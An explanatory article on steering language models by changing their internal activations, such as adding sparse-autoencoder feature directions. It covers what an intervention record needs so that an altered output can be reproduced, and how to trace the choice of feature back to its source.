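# Records of interventions on a language model's internals, and what they explain about its outputs

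## What is an intervention on a language model's internals?

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of calculations, and ends with a probability for every possible next piece of text. An intervention on its internals is a deliberate change to numbers partway through that series. Engineers and researchers make such changes while the model runs, without changing the prompt, and the model's output may differ as a result. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, increased an internal quantity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to talk about the bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a follow-up that aimed to reduce social bias in the model's answers.

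Someone who reads the altered text cannot see any of this. If anybody kept an intervention record, which is a stored description of the change, they can consult that. How much the record explains depends on the kind of change it describes, so some background on the model's internals comes first.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026, *Steering LLMs?*). To generate text, a program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a special token that marks the end. The program can take the most probable token, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities,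 so that a token with probability 0.20 is picked one time in five on average.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers: hundreds of them in a small model, tens of thousands in some large ones. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward part (often "MLP"), which processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector that was already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer the model converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token, called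 a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever enters it stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it out. The same is true of anything a researcher adds, which makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene.

Information also moves in one direction along the text, from earlier tokens to later ones. Jørgensen and Hansen give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model's vector for "bar" is the same in both sentences, since nothing that comes after "bar" can affect it. A change at layer 15 on one token therefore doesn't affect earlier tokens or the first fourteen layers at that token. It can affect the later layers at that token and, through attention, later tokens. It can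 also have an indirect effect, because if it leads the program to pick a different token, that token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute everything afterwards.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

The residual stream vector at one layer and one token is an activation. People can seldom interpret its individual numbers, so researchers look for directions in the space of activations. They hypothesize that a model represents a concept as a direction, and that it fits in more directions than the space has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. Under this hypothesis, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, plus noise (*Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

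A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns such a dictionary from examples of activations. It has an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those values. For an activation h and a dictionary of m features:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here z is the list of feature values, and dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector that stands for that feature in the model's own space. W_enc, b_enc and b_dec are numbers that the SAE learns in training. The function σ sets small or negative values to zero, so most features are off at any given token. Papers also call a feature a "latent". The rebuilt activation ĥ never matches the original exactly, and the difference is the reconstruction error:

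e = h − ĥ

Training reduces the error while penalising the SAE for activating many features at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. That is a good compression, but it left up to 35% of the variance in e, outside any feature. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

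Training gives each feature a number but no name. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is number 31,164,353 in the 34-million-feature dictionary, and that number identifies it only in that dictionary. To label a feature, people (or another language model) look at the passages where it is most active and write down what these have in common. The label therefore describes the inputs that activate the feature, not the effect of amplifying it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a feature in Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google, that is active on the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated the word "school", much as if the previous word had been "primary".

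### The main forms of intervention

The simplest intervention adds a direction to the activation:

h' = h + αd

The number α is the strength, and a negative α pushes in the opposite direction. The direction d can be a feature's decoder direction, as in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models. It can also come from another source, such as the average difference between activations on two sets of texts. The addition is the same at every token where it applies, however active the feature already was.

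Fixing a feature's value, which papers call clamping, works differently. The engineer runs the encoder, replaces the value zᵢ of the chosen feature with a number c, runs the decoder, and adds the reconstruction error back so that the part of the activation outside the dictionary survives. Jørgensen and Hansen spell out these steps, following Templeton and colleagues. Since every other feature value stays as it was, almost everything cancels, and what remains is

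h' = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

So clamping is also an addition, with a strength that depends on the token. If c = 6, clamping adds 4dᵢ where the feature's activation is 2, adds 6dᵢ where it is 0, and subtracts 3dᵢ where it is 9. A fixed addition with α = 6 would add 6dᵢ in all three cases.

Removing a feature, or ablating it, is clamping with c = 0:

h' = h − zᵢdᵢ

This changes nothing at tokens where the feature is off. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example with measured probabilities. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing one feature at every position but the first raises that to 0.403. A statistical method for finding relevant features had ranked this feature 23rd. Removing the feature it ranked first barely moved the probability, although that edit was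 four times larger. Guo and colleagues picked the example after the fact as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a feature's rank in a search doesn't always match the effect of changing it.

There are many variants. Some researchers replace a feature's value with its average over a set of prompts, or with its value on a different prompt (patching). *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes a method called COAST that rotates the activation towards a direction until it reaches a chosen angle, without changing its length. A method's name does not always indicate its formula. "Clamping" in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) first subtracts the activation's existing component along the direction, and uses no encoder value. Arad and colleagues steer by raising a feature's value and passing the result through the decoder. Their formula does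 not add back the reconstruction error, e, so it would change the activation by −e even at a strength of zero.

Strengths are no more comparable than names, because the same number can mean a small change on one scale and a large change on another. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features in Gemma 2 to values between 100 and 575. Anthropic's researchers varied a "steering factor" between −20 and 20 in Claude 3 Sonnet, and found that scores on a general knowledge test stayed fairly steady between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply beyond that range. Arad and colleagues multiply the strength by the highest feature value on the prompt.

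An intervention's effect also depends on which tokens it is applied to. Anthropic's researchers steered the model across the entire prompt, including the user's question, and noted that this may have changed how the model processed the question as well as how it answered. An engineer can limit the intervention to the first few tokens, or apply it only while the model generates its reply.

All of these interventions last only while software keeps applying them. An engineer can also edit the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and that edit stays in place until someone reverses it.

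### An invented example

In an invented example, a shop uses a language model to answer customers. Someone has trained an SAE on layer 15 of the model, and feature 4,217 is labeled "offering a refund". An engineer sets the service to amplify this feature with strength 6 at every token the model generates. The update rule is h' = h + 6d, where d is the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1.

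A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and the model's reply so far is "We can offer you a". Given the same text up to this point, the model would assign the token "refund" a probability of 0.20 with the intervention off, but assigns it 0.50 with the intervention on. The program draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, and the model writes "refund".

The odds of "refund" went from 4 to 1 against to even. If the model's other scores had stayed the same, this would correspond to raising the logit of "refund" by ln 4, or about 1.39. The intervention moved a vector at layer 15 by a length of 6, which is in a different unit from the logit, and the remaining layers turned that movement into the change in logits.

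Someone looking into this reply, perhaps a manager who has to honour the refund, might want to know what was changed. One can describe the change in full by listing the model, the layer, the feature and its dictionary, the rule, the strength, the tokens, and anything else needed to reproduce the reply.

The manager might instead want to know why feature 4,217 was chosen rather than another. The answer depends on the people and tools involved in the selection. Perhaps the engineer searched the feature labels for "refund" and took the top result, or perhaps a program ranked all features by how well they separated polite replies from rude ones and put this one first. The arithmetic at layer 15 would be the same in both cases.

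Or the manager might ask why the model wrote "refund" to this customer, which neither of the other answers settles. The probability was already 0.20 without the intervention, so the model could have written the same word anyway. The label could also be wrong about what the added direction does. And the intervention had been running since the first word of the reply, so it may have helped produce "We can offer you a". If so, a comparison that holds those words fixed misses part of its effect. Finding out requires comparing runs with and without the change and examining the layers between the change and the output.

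### Trace and causal account

A trace records which steps took place and in what order, while a causal account describes what would have happened otherwise and through which steps the difference arose. Cheney (2010), in *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance*, compared causal models with provenance records, which document how a computer program arrived at a result. In a causal model, every quantity comes with a function that fixes its value from the quantities before it, so one can change a quantity and work out the rest. Cheney points out that a provenance record can reproduce the result correctly for the original input and still give no insight into how the result depends on that input. In the extreme case, the record contains only the result, with no connection to anything else. In the refund example, a trace would record that the message arrived, the service added 6d at layer 15 for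 each token of the reply, the probability of "refund" came out at 0.50, and the program drew "refund". A causal account also needs the probability from a run without the intervention, 0.20, and the route by which the addition at layer 15 changed the probability at the end.

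## What must be recorded so that an altered output can be reproduced?

A trace of the refund reply helps an outsider only if it is exact enough to run again. "We amplified the refund feature at layer 15" is too vague, because an engineer would have to guess a dozen settings, and a wrong guess about almost any of them could change the reply. To test an intervention record, an engineer replays it by running the model again from the record, with or without the intervention, and comparing the result with the original.

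### The fields of an intervention record

The record has to identify the model and the SAE, and names don't do this reliably. Gemma 2 2B comes in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, and an engineer can attach the same SAE to either. A developer can also replace the files behind a name without changing the name. The record therefore needs hashes of the model's weights, the SAE and the tokenizer, since another tokenizer could split the same text into different tokens. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, and it will almost certainly change if even one number in the file does. Feature 4,217 of another SAE would be a different feature, so the feature number is of little use without the SAE's hash. An engineer can guard against losing the SAE by storing the direction d itself, which is only a list of numbers.

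"Layer 15" can mean the vector that enters layer 15 or the one that leaves it, and some software counts layers from 0 while other software counts from 1. Someone who is off by one layer will add the direction to activations that the SAE was not trained on.

Token positions can also be ambiguous. *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024), a tutorial for a software library that runs interventions, describes position 3 as the third token. But the code counts from 0, so in the tutorial's sentence "The capital of Spain is" it changes the fourth token, "Spain". Even "every token of the reply" is ambiguous, because the intervention could start at the reply's first token or at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the probabilities for that first token. If the reply begins with "We", only the earlier start could have affected that choice.

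The record also needs the update rule as a formula, because "amplified to 6" could mean either adding 6d to the activation, where d is the feature's direction, or clamping the feature to 6. If the activation passes through the SAE, the record must show whether the software adds the reconstruction error back. The record must also include the length of d, because adding 6d shifts the activation by 6 if d has length 1, but by 12 if d has length 2.

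The record must also include the full prompt, meaning everything the model received. The shop's service probably puts its own instructions before the customer's message, so a replay from the message alone would start from a different text. Storing the token numbers is safer than storing the text because it preserves stray spaces and the markers that separate speakers.

The sampler is the part of the program that picks each token. Its main setting is the temperature, which divides the logits before softmax. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 the ratio between any two of them is squared, so a token that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. Temperature 0 means always taking the most probable token, called greedy decoding. Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens or penalize repetition. If the sampler draws at random, the record needs the seed,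 a number that determines the pseudo-random draws. The probability of "refund" in the example was 0.50, so without the seed a replay would produce "refund" only about half the time, even if every other entry were correct.

The last group of fields covers what affects the arithmetic: the number format, the type and number of GPUs, the software versions and the number of requests the GPU was processing together. Many services use BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits and keeps only two or three significant digits.

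For the refund reply, the full record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | hash of the weights; hash of the tokenizer |
| SAE | hash of the layer 15 dictionary |
| Place | residual stream, leaving layer 15, counting from 1 |
| Tokens | every token of the reply, starting at "We"; no prompt tokens |
| Feature | 4,217, labeled "offering a refund" |
| Update rule | h' = h + αd, with d the decoder direction scaled to length 1 |
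| Strength | α = 6 |
| Reconstruction error | unaffected, since the rule never replaces h with the SAE's reconstruction |
| Prompt | token numbers of the shop's instructions and the customer's message |
| Sampler | temperature 1, no tokens discarded, no penalties |
| Seed | 20417, with a fresh sequence of draws for each reply |
| Arithmetic | BF16; GPU type and count; software versions; batch size at each token |
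| Output | the reply's tokens and the probability of each (0.50 for "refund") |
| Feature value at "a" | 0 before the change, 1.4 after it |

An entry on how the engineer came to choose feature 4,217 belongs in the record too, although a replay would work without it.

### Requested and achieved values

The table gives a strength of 6 but a feature value of only 1.4, and both are correct. The strength is the distance the engineer asked to move the activation along d. The SAE's encoder computes the feature value from the altered activation, using its own weights.

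Before the function σ sets small values to zero, the encoder computes a pre-activation for feature i:

aᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

Here wᵢ is the row of W_enc that belongs to the feature, and bᵢ is its entry in b_enc. Adding αdᵢ to the activation gives

aᵢ' = wᵢ · (h + αdᵢ) + bᵢ = aᵢ + α(wᵢ · dᵢ)

The pre-activation rises by α times the dot product of the feature's encoder and decoder directions. Training doesn't force that product to equal 1. Suppose it is 0.3 for feature 4,217 and α = 6, so the rise is 1.8. If the pre-activation at the token "a" was −0.4, it becomes 1.4, and the feature's value goes from 0 to 1.4. If it was −2.5, it becomes −0.7, and the feature's value stays at 0 even though the model's vector has moved just as far. Some SAEs also set a value to 0 unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. With a threshold of 1.5, even the 1.4 would become 0.

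Clamping has the same gap. The formula from the previous section adds (c − zᵢ)dᵢ, so for an active feature with value zᵢ, the encoder then computes zᵢ + (c − zᵢ)(wᵢ · dᵢ). If an engineer clamps a feature from 2 to 6 and the dot product is 0.3, the encoder computes 2 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.2. The pre-activation of every other feature j also changes by α(wⱼ · dᵢ), which is seldom exactly zero because the directions in a dictionary overlap. The encoder may therefore compute changed values for dozens of features when the record lists only one.

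Rounding can widen the gap. If the vectors in the shop's model have 2,500 entries, a typical entry of 6d is about 6/√2500 = 0.12. Between 32 and 64, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.25, so adding 0.12 to an entry of 40 gives 40.12, which rounds back to 40 and leaves the entry unchanged. BF16 values are closer together at smaller magnitudes, so smaller entries keep more of the change.

Anyone who compares an intervention with the feature's natural range has to know whether the recorded number is the strength setting or the value the feature actually reached. A strength of 6 might look extreme for a feature that seldom exceeds 3 on ordinary text, while the achieved value of 1.4 would look normal.

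### A log with one entry per token

One line giving the feature and strength is enough for the whole refund reply, because the service adds the same vector at every token. A system that can choose a different feature at each token needs a line for every token. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) describes such a system, called CRL, and proposes its log as a tool for studying the model.

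The experiments mainly used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 16,000 features per layer. Before the model produces each token, a small network called the policy takes the activation at one layer, scores every feature and picks the highest. The software then adds that feature's decoder direction, multiplied by a fixed strength, to the activation. A masking rule limits the choice to a small starting set plus any feature that has already been active in the same text. During training, the policy tried out features and received a reward when the final answer was correct or, for harmful requests, when a classifier judged that the model had refused. A second network, the critic, learned to predict the reward. For each token, the log contains the feature, the layer and the critic's prediction. During evaluation, the policy always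 takes its top choice and the model decodes greedily, which removes deliberate randomness.

Each task had its own policy and its own layer. The scores are percentages, averaged over three seeds:

| Task | Layer | Without steering | With CRL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 24 | 52.06 | 55.37 | +3.31 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 25 | 30.30 | 30.49 | +0.19 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (social bias) | 5 | 60.17 | 65.86 | +5.69 |
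| BBQ, unambiguous questions | 5 | 84.38 | 84.85 | +0.47 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 8 | 3.78 | 4.00 | +0.22 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20 | 54.62 | 55.65 | +1.03 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 21 | 41.46 | 49.12 | +7.66 |
| XSTest (not refusing harmless requests) | 12 | 86.35 | 87.62 | +1.27 |

On a larger model, LLaMA-3.1 8B, the gain on MMLU was 0.92 points, and the score on XSTest fell by 1.90.

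The policy's choices contributed little to the largest gain, which was on HarmBench. Steering with randomly chosen features raised the score to 45.35, about halfway to CRL's result, and always amplifying the most active feature raised it to 48.03. CRL scored 1.09 points higher than that, a difference smaller than its own standard deviation of 1.59 across seeds. The same classifier gave the rewards and scored the test, so the gain may partly reflect how that classifier scores, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. The policy's choices mattered more on the ambiguous BBQ questions. Random features lowered the score to 58.36 and the most active feature left it at 59.94, while CRL reached 65.86, though with a standard deviation of 3.03.

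The MMLU result is the most instructive one for anyone who relies on a log, because most of CRL's gain there probably came from correcting the answer format. The model has to answer with a letter from A to D, and without steering Gemma often produced an asterisk or a blank, which counts as wrong. Cho and colleagues compared CRL with constrained decoding, which restricts the answer to those four letters and leaves the activations alone. On a single seed, the unsteered model scored 51.5%, constrained decoding 55.19% and CRL 55.55%, so restricting the format reproduces about 3.7 of CRL's 4.05 points. Two methods can reach similar scores by getting different questions right, but the invalid answers also disappeared under CRL, which supports the format explanation. The remaining 0.36 points come from one seed and could be noise.

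The log for this experiment had no gaps. Each answer was one token long and was paired with one feature at layer 24. An engineer who also had the other settings could have replayed every answer, but could not have learned from the log that the interventions mostly got the model to print a letter. Cho and colleagues found that out by running a different experiment that involved no features.

Feature labels don't fill this gap, because it is risky to read the label in a log as the reason an answer changed. On GSM8K, the researchers counted how often steering changed an answer in problems where a given feature appeared in the log. For a feature labeled as instances of the word "vice", 11 answers went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. For one labeled "mathematical expressions or equations", 1 answer went from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. These counts are small and come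 from lists of the most and least successful features, and a GSM8K answer can involve hundreds of interventions, so they don't isolate the effect of any one feature.

The paper also shows how an unrecorded setting can make results hard to interpret. In the main results, Gemma scores 54.62% on GSM8K without steering. When Cho and colleagues applied the MMLU policy to GSM8K, the score was 31.01%, which they report as 10.31 points below the unsteered model. That puts the unsteered model at 41.32%. They describe this baseline as the unsteered score at the MMLU policy's layer, but an unsteered model has no steering layer, so something else must have differed between the runs. The discrepancy also affects another result. When they let the steering strength vary from token to token, the GSM8K score dropped from 55.65% to between 40.33% and 41.47%, and they concluded that the policy had adapted to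 a fixed strength. But those scores are very close to 41.32%. If these runs used the same settings as the transfer test, varying the strength merely removed CRL's small benefit. A list of settings for each run would show which explanation is right.

### How research software stores interventions

Several tools already let people save and share interventions. In pyvene, the library from Wu's tutorial, an engineer describes an intervention in a dictionary with entries such as the layer, the component and the type of change, and the library can write this to a file and load it again. The configuration printed in the tutorial is incomplete, although Wu says the file "tells everything about your configuration". It has "PLACEHOLDER" in place of the inserted vector and "None" for the model type. The engineer passes the token positions separately when running the model. In an example that makes a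 small model write a happier story, the engineer also passes the vector for "Happy" and its multiplier, 0.3, in this step. Wu notes that anyone who takes vectors from other example texts still needs access to those texts, and suggests uploading them separately.

The current reference page, Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.configuration_intervenable_model.IntervenableConfig*, lists arguments for the place and type of an intervention, the order of several interventions, and constant vectors. It lists no named argument for the prompt, the seed or the number format. Omitting these is reasonable because the library is designed to let researchers reuse one intervention on many inputs, but a saved pyvene configuration therefore covers about half of an intervention record.

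Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, took another approach. Their library, nnsight, builds an "intervention graph" instead of executing a researcher's code line by line. The graph describes the operations to perform and how they depend on each other, and nnsight can send it to a remote service that runs the model. NDIF, the project behind the service, lists support for all the fundamental operations of PyTorch, the framework in which researchers write most models, so a graph can express nearly any update rule exactly. Since another machine has to execute the graph, the researcher has to specify the formula exactly rather than describe it informally in a paper. The service also spreads very large models over several GPUs, and that arrangement is part of the computation.

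Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, gives features addresses. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* gives the format as [MODEL_ID]@[SAE_ID]:[FEATURE_INDEX]. A page on the site links an address to further details. For one SAE on Pythia-70M, a small research model, Neuronpedia lists the repository path, the exact point in the model where the SAE reads its input, the number format and the training data. An address and a path only point to files, so a hash is also needed to establish that the files haven't changed.

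Neuronpedia also runs interventions on request. The documentation's example amplifies feature 3,124 of an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The request contains the prompt, the feature, a strength of 38.5, a strength multiplier of 4, a method called "SIMPLE_ADDITIVE", a temperature of 0.5 and a seed of 16. The reply includes the text both with and without steering. This is closer to a full record than a pyvene configuration, but to reproduce the result on another machine, an engineer would still need the hashes, the number format and the formula that the method uses. For example, if the formula multiplies the strength by the multiplier, the actual strength is 154.

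### Replay and its numerical limits

To replay an output, the engineer first checks that the hashes match, then runs the model with the recorded prompt, intervention and seed and compares the new tokens with the old ones. If the original service also stored an unsteered output, the engineer can help locate errors by running the model again with the intervention off and comparing the two unsteered outputs. If they differ, the fault lies outside the intervention.

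Matching text is weak evidence that a record is correct, because different records can produce the same text. Suppose the service used a strength of 6 but someone recorded 5. In the refund example, a strength of 6 raised the log-odds of "refund" by 1.39. If the effect is proportional to the strength, a strength of 5 raises them by 1.16, and the probability of "refund" is 0.44 instead of 0.50. Under greedy decoding, the model would write "refund" in both cases, provided no other token was more likely. Comparing the new probability with the original would reveal the error, which is a good reason to store the probability along with the text.

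A replay can also fail when every entry is right. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. In BF16, the numbers just above 256 are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. GPU software often keeps running totals in a more precise format, which reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

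To save time, a service processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which fast GPU code adds numbers depends on the size of the batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) reports that, as a result, the same prompt at temperature zero can produce one text when the model processes it alone and another when it is part of a batch. The order of addition affects the last digits of the probabilities, which matters when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), greedy decoding picks "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another, and everything after that word can then differ too.

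Rounding differences can also change a randomly sampled output, even with the same seed. A typical sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that interval contains it. If "refund" covers 0 to 0.50 and the seed yields 0.4995, a rounding difference that lowers the probability of "refund" to 0.499 makes the sampler pick a different token.

People who work on this disagree about the main source of the variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* lists several causes, including GPU code in which parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes an analysis in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model's forward pass usually contains no such additions. The company attributes the variation mainly to batch size, which changes with the number of requests on a server. The distinction matters for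 records because a service can log its batch sizes, but nobody can record the order in which thousands of parallel processes finish. For a full replay, the service would have to log the batch size for every token, since other requests may join or leave the batch while the model is writing.

A more precise number format makes outputs much easier to reproduce. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Results varied substantially in BF16 and moderately in FP16, which are both 16-bit formats, but were almost identical in the 32-bit format FP32. This only helps if the original run used FP32. Replaying a BF16 reply in FP32 gives stable results, but the calculation is slightly different from the original and the weights take up twice the memory. Thinking Machines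 Lab has also published code that keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size, but this too only helps if the service was already using it when it produced the disputed reply.

An engineer can check the record by turning the intervention on and feeding the model the recorded reply one token at a time, instead of letting the sampler choose the tokens. A different choice at one position then can't change the text that follows, so the engineer can compare the probabilities at every token. Repeating this at several batch sizes shows how much rounding alone changes them. If the probability of "refund" stays between 0.497 and 0.503 across these runs, a recorded value of 0.50 fits, but a recorded value of 0.44 means that some entry in the record is wrong.

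## How is an altered feature traced to what selected it?

Whoever chooses a feature to alter has to record the reason at the time, by linking the intervention record to its selection source, meaning the data set, label search, score, trained policy or person that led to the feature. Without that link, an engineer can replay the refund reply, confirm every number in the record, and still not know why someone amplified feature 4,217 rather than any of the thousands of others in the dictionary. The documented chain from the output back to the selection source is the output's provenance.

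### What each selection source must leave behind

Many engineers start by running the model on two contrasting sets of examples, such as replies that offer a refund and similar replies that don't. They then pick the feature whose value differs most between the sets. To repeat this, someone else needs the texts, the layer, the tokens at which the engineer read the activations, and the rule for combining those activations. The rule can change which feature is picked. Suppose one feature reaches 10 on two tokens of a 50-token reply and is off elsewhere, while another stays at 1 throughout. The first scores higher if the engineer takes the highest value in the reply (10 against 1), but the second scores higher if the engineer takes the average (1 against 0.4).

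Searching by label is quicker. The engineer types "refund" into a site such as Neuronpedia and gets a list of features with matching labels. Those labels depend on the example passages they are based on. For one feature of an SAE for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Neuronpedia draws its examples from 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, all from a collection of chatbot conversations. Labels also change. Neuronpedia has announced a refresh of its automatic labels for Gemma Scope, so the same query may give different results before and after it. The engineer should therefore save the query, the full ordered list of results, and that day's labels.

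An attribution score estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. A common version multiplies the feature's value by a slope:

Aᵢ = zᵢ × ∂L/∂zᵢ

L could be the logit of "refund", and the slope ∂L/∂zᵢ is the rate at which that logit rises as the feature's value increases. Goodfire, a company that builds tools for interpreting models, designed a gradient-based attribution method to find useful interventions on Llama 3 8B. A record that relies on such scores should include the formula, the prompts and the exact quantity L. In the refund example, feature 4,217 had a value of 0 at the token "a" before the intervention, so the formula above gives it a score of 0 there, even if amplifying it would raise the logit a lot. A score based on the slope alone might rank it first.

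*CorrSteer* (2025) describes a method that selects features by their correlation with correct answers. The model answers a set of questions, and the software notes the highest value each feature reaches while the model writes each answer. It then correlates these values with the outcome y, which is higher for a correct answer:

rᵢ = Cov(zᵢ, y) / √(Var(zᵢ) · Var(y))

The method takes the best feature overall or the best one in each layer, and one variant drops features that don't help on validation questions. The strength is the feature's average value on the successful answers, so it comes from the same data. Tracing the choice of feature or its strength requires the questions, the model's answers, the grades and the rule for combining a feature's values across tokens. When the developers changed that rule to use each feature's average value instead of its highest, the score on HarmBench,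 which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, fell to 0%.

The *CorrSteer* project page presents it as an advantage that every steering decision is traceable to specific, readable features. Tracing those features to the grades that selected them is a separate step, which two controls on the page test. When the developers shuffled the grades before computing the correlations, the steered Gemma 2 2B scored 6.24% on MMLU, and with randomly chosen features it scored 6.29%. So the real grades do matter. But the unsteered model scored 52.21% and random guessing gives 25%, so the steering in both controls was harmful, and probably stopped the model from printing valid letters. A feature with no effect would have been much harder to beat, because it would have left the score at 52.21%.

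The developers split the selected features into structural and semantic ones. The semantic features alone raised the score to 55.12%, compared with 55.48% for the full set, so the developers concluded that most of the gain comes from knowledge rather than formatting. However, Cho and colleagues got almost the same score just by restricting the answer format, so a feature classified as semantic could still be correcting the format.

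A trained policy, such as the one in Control Reinforcement Learning, chooses features without a search query or example set to record. The record instead needs a hash of the policy's weights, the training data, the reward and the scores of the features it nearly chose. With these an engineer can recompute any choice, but the scores don't give a reason that a person could assess.

When a person chooses, the record should include what they tried and rejected, so that readers can allow for bias in the choice. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied models that return to the topic while steering pushes them away from it. For Llama 3.3 70B, they used an SAE trained on layer 50 but steered at layer 33, where the results were clearer. For Gemma 2 27B, they tried layers 22 and 34 and kept the one that showed more of the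 behavior. They report these choices and acknowledge that picking the Llama layer after seeing results could introduce bias.

### The chain for the refund reply

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model of provenance called PROV in 2013. In PROV, an entity is a thing, such as a file, a label or a reply. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, and can be a person, an organization or a program acting on someone's behalf. PROV gives the links between these fixed names, such as "used" for an activity's inputs, "wasGeneratedBy" for its products and "wasAssociatedWith" for its agents.

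Suppose the shop's engineer typed "refund" into a label search, got three features and took the first. The chain would look like this:

| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the SAE | layer 15 activations, seed | dictionary with feature 4,217 | SAE developer |
| Labeling | passages where the feature is active | label "offering a refund" | language model, on the developer's behalf |
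| Searching | all labels, the query "refund" | list of three features | search tool, on the engineer's behalf |
| Choosing | the list | decision to use 4,217 | engineer |
| Configuring | the decision, the direction d | intervention record with α = 6 | engineer |
| Replying | customer's message, model, intervention record | reply containing "refund" | service, on the shop's behalf |

The manager can read the table from the bottom up. The service used a record that the engineer wrote, the engineer picked the feature from a list, and the list depended on a label written by a language model. The engineer is responsible for choosing the feature and setting the strength, but not for the label. An investigator who finds that the label is wrong can also follow the links in the other direction, to every other intervention chosen with labels from the same run.

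These links form a trace, but "used" means only that the activity had the entity as an input. For example, the search used every label in the dictionary, and most had no effect on the list. PROV has a separate relation for an entity that derives from another, but that too is a statement somebody enters into the record. To find out whether the label made a difference, the engineer would have to repeat the search with a different label.

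### How much the source changes the result

Two interventions for the same behavior can work very differently if they are built from different sources. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, using three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 20 target behaviors, such as mentioning coffee, using many emojis, refusing, or giving nonsensical but readable answers. For each target, they collected activations from an instruction and a question without an answer, from the same text followed by a suitable answer, or from the answer alone. They took the activations either at the last token or as an average over all tokens.

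They then turned the activations into directions with the same standard methods each time and added those directions while the model answered unrelated questions. Another language model judged whether the answer showed the target behavior and stayed readable. These are the success rates:

| Source text | Activation read | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
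| Prompt only | last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | average | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | average | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | last token | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
| Answer only | average | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

The best source succeeded more than twice as often as the worst. But Ye and colleagues picked the best layer and strength for each source from a common range, so the settings could differ between sources. The rates are also probably higher than an engineer would get with settings fixed in advance. When they chose the settings on separate questions, the prompt-only source with the last token still beat the average over answers. Only one of their five methods selects SAE features, and they didn't run it on Qwen, so the evidence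 is stronger for directions in general than for features.

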